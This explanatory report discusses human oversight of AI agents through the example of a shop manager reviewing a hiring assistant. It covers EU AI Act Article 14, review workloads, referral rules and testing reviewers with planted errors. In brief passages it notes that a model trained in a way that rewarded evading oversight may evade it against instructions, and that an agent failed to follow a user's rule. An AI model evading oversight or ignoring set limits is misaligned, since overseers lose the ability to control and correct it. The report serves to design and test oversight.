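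They also doubt that training on people's preferences can secure good behaviour, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which weakens human feedback as a corrective. This trend also counts against their own conjecture, because careless approvals do less harm in training when developers rely less on users' approvals. However, a model that supplies the feedback may have learned the same preference for confident summaries.

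### Judgement before the run

If people judge poorly while an agent is running, they could do more of the judging beforehand. Baum and colleagues proposed this in September 2026 and called it anticipatory oversight. They start from the dilemma that reviewing every action uses up the time a person hoped to save, while reviewing only the totals reveals a harmful pattern after the harm is done.

Under this proposal, the manager sets the agent's terms before the run, as in the first stage of the decision cycle, and revises them after reading the records. She also decides when the agent must come back to her. As in ordinary supervision, she still answers questions during the run, but only where she decided in advance that her judgement would matter. For example, she could have the agent stop and consult her if it is about to reject nearly everyone with a career break.

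A new human colleague would need fewer instructions, because she would pick up the shop's ways from conversation and the manager could ask her whether she saw why something mattered. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with an agent, so the manager has to spell out the wider aims, or "distal reasons", that people normally leave unsaid. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the reasons for braking or merging at a given moment and still fail to serve its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the assistant might word every letter correctly and still fail to serve the shop's aim of giving people a fair chance after years away from work.

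Baum and colleagues judge whether an agent takes account of a reason by asking whether it would behave differently if the reason were different. The manager could test this by running the assistant twice on the same old applications, once with an instruction to welcome career breaks and once without, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

Their proposal can fail at four stages: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The shop manager might leave out an important rule, or the settings might not express what she meant. The agent might not follow a rule, as happened to Summer Yue, or nobody might read the records afterwards.

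Baum and colleagues' account is philosophical, and they present no trial with users. Their approach requires less attention from the manager, which the evidence suggests is sensible, but more foresight, which may be just as scarce. A manager who has never hired anyone will not think of the career breaks. Claude Code users' readiness to reject plans is a hopeful sign that people engage before a run, but rejecting an unwanted plan is easier than spotting a danger in it. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that a written agenda creates an illusion of control.

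### Article 14 and agents

The AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, so Article 14 will apply to an agent with a high-risk use. One of the paper's examples is an agent that ranks job candidates and drafts the rejection e-mails.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the article suits such systems, because they think it assumes that people can follow what the system is doing in real time and that its actions can technically be halted or reversed. They argue that a kill switch needs someone to foresee the events that should trigger it, and that returning a system to an earlier state does not help if it has already done something irreversible. The point about triggers applies to automatic cut-offs, since a manager with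 a stop button can act on suspicion alone, though she has to be watching. Gardhouse and colleagues leave out the article's requirement on automation bias, the requirement most relevant to approval prompts.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic that providers can apply Article 14, though with trade-offs. They warn that if training rewarded a model for evading oversight, it may do so even when its instructions clearly forbid it, so the limits on an agent have to lie outside the model. They also argue that if reviewing irreversible actions afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk, those actions need confirmation prompts, a way to undo them where possible, and limits on the agent's freedom that the deployer can adjust. Because Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider's risk assessment determines which actions need a person's consent beforehand.

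Anthropic's testers show that a confirmation prompt may achieve little when a person has already answered fifty that day. A provider that adds a prompt to every step could claim to have followed this advice and still leave applicants unprotected. Nannini and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: pause only the steps that depend on the person's answer. The assistant could keep arranging interviews with the people the manager has already chosen while the refusals wait for her, so she would feel less pressure to approve them.

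The Act is less clear about who must put such measures into practice. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider must build them in or describe them, but the Act barely obliges the deployer to carry them out. This may understate the deployer's duty, since deployers must follow the instructions for use and Article 13 requires those instructions to set out the oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues accept the duty to follow instructions but doubt that it extends to complex arrangements. They also point out that a company selling a hiring agent often builds it on another company's model, and that the Act does not require the model's provider to disclose enough for the seller to explain how the agent might fail.

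Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways its provider cannot trace. When they wrote in April 2026, these requirements were due to apply that August. Providers of agents used in hiring now have until December 2027 to meet them.

Until then, the shop manager can apply a simpler test from data protection law. In February 2026 guidance, summarised by Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority advised that an agent should not do all three of these things at once without human oversight: process material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. Her hiring assistant does all three, since strangers write the CVs, the CVs are full of personal details, and its letters determine who gets an interview. If she cannot supervise it properly, she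 can let it draft letters but not send them, though she would then have to read the drafts.

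## Designing adequate oversight and testing it

If the shop's assistant is allowed to draft letters but not send them, the manager can stop a wrong refusal, but she can also send all 480 refusals with one click. Product design and working conditions can make a careful review more likely, though researchers have tested few of the possible measures on work like hers.

Mitchell and colleagues listed measures from research on automation, interface design and human attention, and proposed some of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a similar survey, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It has more on working conditions and on the people whom decisions affect. Neither publication reports a new experiment.

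### Eight measures across the decision cycle

Each measure in the table serves at least one of the four conditions of effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

| Stage | Measure | Condition it mainly serves | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Limits on what the assistant may open, change or send | Causal power | Time to set up; some work stays manual | Common in practice, but its effect on errors is unclear |
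| Review | The reviewer records her own view first | Epistemic access, self-control | Extra reading | Some experiments with other decision tools |
| Review | Evidence beside each claim | Epistemic access | Development work for the provider; time to check | Experiments with mixed results |
| Review | Referral to someone who knows the subject | Epistemic access | The expert's time, and a wait | Mostly simulations of which cases to refer |
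| Review | Authority to refuse without penalty | Causal power, fitting intentions | Slower work | Cases in which it was missing |
| Action | Drafts held until a person releases them | Causal power | Delay | Tests of approval prompts, with poor results |
| Action | Reversible actions | Causal power | Storage and delay | Familiar in ordinary software, proposed for agents |
| Correction | Appeal for those affected | Epistemic access, causal power | Staff time | Recommended, but largely untested |

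The manager should set limits first, because they hold even when she is tired. She can limit how many steps the assistant takes and which files and tools it can use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 68% of the systems run at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Step limits are therefore common, but the study doesn't show that ten is the right number. The shop's assistant could stop after ranking 20 applicants, so that the manager can catch any misunderstanding of the job early. Someone has to be there to restart it, which takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

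The manager could write down whom she would invite from 30 of the applications before she opens the ranking. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and note that it also leaves a record for later analysis. At five minutes per application, this step takes two and a half hours. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a provider that builds in this step could lose customers to one that doesn't. The shop's owner may therefore have to require it.

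For each claim about a candidate, such as "has managed staff", the assistant could also quote the line of the CV it is based on. The manager can check a quoted line, whereas a general explanation may only reassure her. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a system gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A quoted line can also mislead if the next line qualifies it, so the manager needs a link to the whole CV.

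Some applications need a second reader, for example when the manager can judge sales experience but not a foreign qualification. The second reader can check her decision or judge the application without knowing what she decided. The EDPS explains that separate judgements reduce the influence of the first person's view. They also double the reading time, and the two readers need a rule for settling disagreements.

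A reviewer needs permission to override the system as well as the technical means to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

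The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an overseer halt the whole system when she suspects a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. The shop's owner could give the manager this authority in writing, but would have to accept that some vacancies would stay open longer.

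The program can show finished drafts in groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. If the program sorted the 480 draft refusals by reason, she could easily see a run of refusals for career breaks. A batch also makes it easy to approve everything at once, so the program could make her release each group separately.

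Making actions reversible gives the reviewer more time to find a mistake. The program can keep a copy of every deleted file and hold each letter for an hour after she releases it. But once an applicant has read a refusal, the shop can only send another letter, and the applicant may already have accepted a different job.

An applicant may also know something that nobody in the shop does, such as that her CV had a second page. To appeal, she needs the name of a person to write to, and someone other than the manager should preferably decide her appeal. If 24 of the 480 appeal and each case takes 15 minutes, the shop spends six hours on appeals. It still has to make its own checks, because many people with a good case will never appeal.

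### The hours that review takes

The figures in this example are illustrative. The assistant makes the wrong choice between an interview and a refusal for 4% of the 500 applicants, or 20 people. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes finds 12 and misses 8. At five minutes per applicant, she needs about 42 hours. At 30 seconds each, she needs about 4 hours, but she would probably catch fewer mistakes.

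Even with an error rate of only 4%, the shop gives half of its interviews to the wrong people. It has only 20 interviews to offer, so each wrong refusal gives a place to someone who should not have it. The 20 mistakes are therefore 10 wrong refusals and 10 wrong invitations.

The manager might save time by giving full review only to consequential or uncertain cases. Selecting by consequence would save little time here, because 480 of the 500 results are refusals. These are the more consequential results, since a wrong refusal is usually final, while an interview can reveal a wrong invitation. Selecting by uncertainty helps more. Suppose she fully reviews the 20 invitations and the 80 refusals closest to the cutoff, and those 80 include 5 of the 10 wrong refusals. The table also assumes that she catches only 20% of the mistakes when she spends 30 seconds on each applicant.

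| Plan | Time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Wrong refusals among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500, five minutes each | About 42 hours | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| All 500, 30 seconds each | About 4 hours | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 20 invitations and the 80 closest refusals, five minutes each | About 8 hours | 9 | 11 | 7 |

The selective plan saves about 33 hours compared with full review but lets through three more mistakes, leaving seven wrong refusals instead of four. Nobody has looked at the applications of five of those seven people. They may well be the ones the assistant misjudged most badly, because a small error leaves a good applicant near the cutoff, but she can be ranked 312th if the assistant doesn't read her second page.

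Reading a random sample of 40 of the other 400 refusals would take the manager more than three hours and give her only about one chance in four of finding any of the five mistakes, though it could still reveal a common fault. For unread pages, a simple program that lists every CV the assistant could not fully open would probably find more in a few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues' inventory includes such automatic checks for properties that need no human judgement.

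A more basic problem with full review is that it saves the manager almost no time, because at five minutes each she reads every application about as carefully as she would without the assistant. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight. If she reads for four hours a day, she needs more than ten working days to finish. If the shop can't spare that much time, it has to review selectively or give the assistant a smaller job.

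### Choosing which cases to refer

Selective review depends on how well a system identifies its own doubtful results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems that audited medical records, for example, checking whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a rule determined which verdicts a clinician should check. Two of the systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases on their own. To reach a target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

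At the same rates, a manager with 500 applications would have to check 196 with one product and 148 with the other. At five minutes each, the product that looked slightly better in an accuracy table would take four more hours. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI company Scale AI, modelled the human review instead of observing it, so real clinicians might need to check more cases. Their procedure is still useful for providers: choose the rule that meets the target with the least human review, then freeze it and test it on cases that were not used to choose it.

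Even a rule that picks out doubtful cases fairly well can miss many errors. In one test of software that gives orthopaedic advice from doctors' notes, about 1,425 results were wrong. An automatic check sent 27.7% of all cases for review, including about 861 of the wrong ones, but accepted the other 564 or so errors, according to *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026). If reviewers then corrected 70% of the errors they received, an assumption no clinician has tested, about 822 errors would remain.

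Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the most suspicious answers are not always the best use of a reviewer's time. Their rule also counts whether she can do anything about the error:

**review value = chance of error × ease of correction × seriousness ÷ cost of checking**

One test compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about company reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review one answer in five. Both methods left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum possible at that capacity. But the queue ranked by risk contained about 43 errors that someone could correct directly from the evidence, while the queue ranked by review value contained about 102.

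The second queue did well because it prioritised errors such as wrong numbers. A more detailed breakdown showed that it missed only 7% of these but missed every answer that claimed more than its evidence supported. In the shop, the manager would correct a misread date but never see the summary that turned two weeks of cover into "managed a shop". Park and colleagues used no human reviewers and set the values for ease and seriousness themselves. A shop that adopts such a rule should decide which errors it must catch before deciding which are easiest to correct.

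### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The 60% catch rate in the example is an assumption. A shop can learn its own rate only by measuring it, and has to keep measuring as the assistant and the staff change. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for such continuous assessment because ineffective human control can fail to protect people and may even leave them worse off.

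One way to test oversight is to plant errors that the tester knows about, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. The owner could take an old vacancy, move 20 applicants to the wrong side of the cutoff and ask the manager to review the results as usual. Old applications are safer than live ones because no real applicant loses an interview if she misses a planted error. But the owner needs a lawful reason to have kept them, and could use invented applications instead.

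According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether her interventions work. The owner should therefore check whether each planted error reaches the outbox. If the manager marks a refusal as wrong and the program drafts it anyway, the oversight has failed even though she caught the error.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 36% to 81%. At those rates, she might miss about 4 to 13 of 20 real mistakes. If she caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

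A realistic test takes a lot of time. If errors make up 4% of the results, as in the example, a test with 20 planted errors needs 500 applications and another 42 hours. The owner could plant them among 100 applications and finish in about eight hours, but a reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth case will probably check more carefully than she does in her normal work. A provider with thousands of customers has the resources to run a better test than any one of them could.

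The choice of errors also affects the result of an oversight test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a planted defect. Participants corrected 28 of the 71 defects with a recorded outcome. The share corrected ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so an employer could make a reviewer look good or bad by choosing the errors.

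The participants' knowledge of Python seemed to matter more than their experience with agents. Beginners corrected 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did. A provider that tests its hiring assistant on experienced recruiters would therefore learn little about how well a first-time manager would oversee it.

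The tester also has to count the correct results that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who reverses all 500 results in a test with 20 errors catches every error but makes 480 new ones.

Planted errors can also help people stay alert. The EDPS describes airport security software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. Participants in the programming experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they corrected rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, because the experiment had no comparison group that didn't see its results.

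Any effect of a warning may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants corrected it half of the time. When one task with correct code came in between, they corrected the defect in only 1 of 11 tasks. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the result supports testing different intervals but is too little evidence for setting a schedule.

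### Review times, override rates and records

A shop can't plant errors every day, so it also needs measures it can take from ordinary work. The manager's confidence is a poor measure. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. They judged their effort somewhat better. Participants who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. Asking managers whether they checked a batch less carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

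Review time is most informative when compared with the difficulty of the work under review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. If the manager spends 40 seconds on a one-page CV and 40 seconds on a six-page one, she is probably not reading the second. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is presumably time spent repairing the code.

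An override rate alone doesn't show whether people are overriding the right decisions. Police officers in Spain followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. That is reasonable if the other 5% were the cases the system got wrong, but alarming if it was wrong more often. In the shop, a manager who reverses 20 results at random has an override rate of 4%, the same as the assistant's error rate, but would correct fewer than one mistake on average. A falling rate is also ambiguous, as it was in the study of code reviews. To learn what a rate means, someone has to re-examine a sample of both the overrides and the approvals. The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10% of the logged decisions.

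Re-examining a decision requires more than a record that someone clicked "approve". *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, uses the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, could the hospital show what she saw, how confident the system claimed to be, which version of the model produced the recommendation, what else she knew, and whether she could still intervene? One participant points out that some of these facts are lost unless the program records them at the time. The discussion is informal, and one contributor was promoting her own framework for such records, but the list is sensible.

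For the shop, a useful record would hold the application, the ranking as it appeared on the screen, the version of the assistant, the manager's earlier view, her decision with a short reason, and whether the letter was still in the outbox. The program can save everything except her reason. If she has to write 480 reasons, she will paste the same sentence into all of them, so the shop might ask for one only when she overrides a result or decides a referred case. The records also contain personal details, so the shop should delete them when it no longer needs them.

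### Watching the person who watches

Measures that reveal poor oversight can also be used to monitor the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If the shop's owner expects five minutes per application, the manager can leave each one open while she serves customers. If he expects a few overrides, she can reverse a few borderline cases that didn't need it. She may also learn what planted errors look like and search only for those.

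More intrusive monitoring does not seem to solve this. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity, breathing, typing and cursor movements. The heart and breathing data did not distinguish people who corrected a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements did not do so reliably. People who corrected a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that counts keystrokes could therefore rate careful reviewers as idle.

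The owner should tell the manager which data the program collects and what he will use them for. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining. It would also be sensible to agree that missed canaries never lead to a penalty on their own. The EDPS checklist similarly includes systemic reviews after failures, to find what went wrong without looking for a scapegoat. A large company could show managers only team averages. A small shop has one reviewer, so its owner will always know whose result it is. It may therefore be better for an outside tester or the provider to hold the individual scores.

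### What to ask of a non-expert

A shop manager can reasonably be expected to say what the job requires, choose among permissions that the product describes in plain words, and compare a quoted claim with a CV. She can also record her own view of a few dozen applicants and stop the assistant if she suspects a problem. She should be free to answer "I can't judge this" and pass the case on.

She can't reasonably be expected to stay alert through 500 letters, notice a pattern that appears only in the totals, or spot an omission in a summary when she hasn't seen the original. She also can't find out how often the assistant fails for people like her applicants.

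Those tasks belong mostly to the provider, which can build the totals, the list of unread files, the held outbox and the decision record once for all its customers. It can also test the whole arrangement with people who have as little training as the intended users, and publish how many planted errors they caught. The shop's owner can't do much of this, but only he can give the manager quiet hours, a limit on her workload and written permission to refuse. He also has to review her oversight when the assistant changes, because an update can make her knowledge of its faults out of date.

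Overseers are usually either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also allows for overseers who are trained to detect failures but don't know the subject. The shop could pair a manager who knows what makes a good sales assistant with a contact at the provider who knows how the software fails. Someone with neither kind of knowledge can still operate the controls, but her approval should not be the only check on a decision that matters to someone else.

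At home, there is nobody between the user and the provider. If the manager asks an assistant about her own medicines, the provider can show its sources and tell her plainly when to see a pharmacist, but it can't make her go or refer her to a colleague. It is reasonable to ask only that she use the answer to prepare questions and not change a dose because of it.

### When not to use the system for the task

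For some systems, no amount of oversight is enough. The EDPS says organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, for example, because a reviewer can't repair an inherently flawed method. Its 2026 checklist adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until it is fixed.

A better-designed assistant may still be unsuitable for a particular task. The manager should not let it decide on refusals if nobody at the shop can recognise a wrong one, if the letters go out before anyone can hold them, or if review leaves more mistakes than the owner would defend to an applicant. She also has little reason to use it if a proper check takes as long as the work itself, as it does in the 42-hour plan.

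The shop should also check how well the reviewer does without the assistant. The owner could have the reviewer judge some of the old applications unaided, then compare those decisions with the ones the reviewer made by reviewing the ranking. If using the assistant leads to fewer wrong refusals, and the improvement justifies the work of reviewing its rankings, the owner has a good reason to keep it.

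If it doesn't, the assistant can still arrange interviews, acknowledge applications and put each applicant's availability into a table with a link to the CV. The shop could also get fewer unsuitable applications by stating in the advertisement that the job includes every Saturday. The manager would then read the remaining applications herself, which might reasonably take a week.
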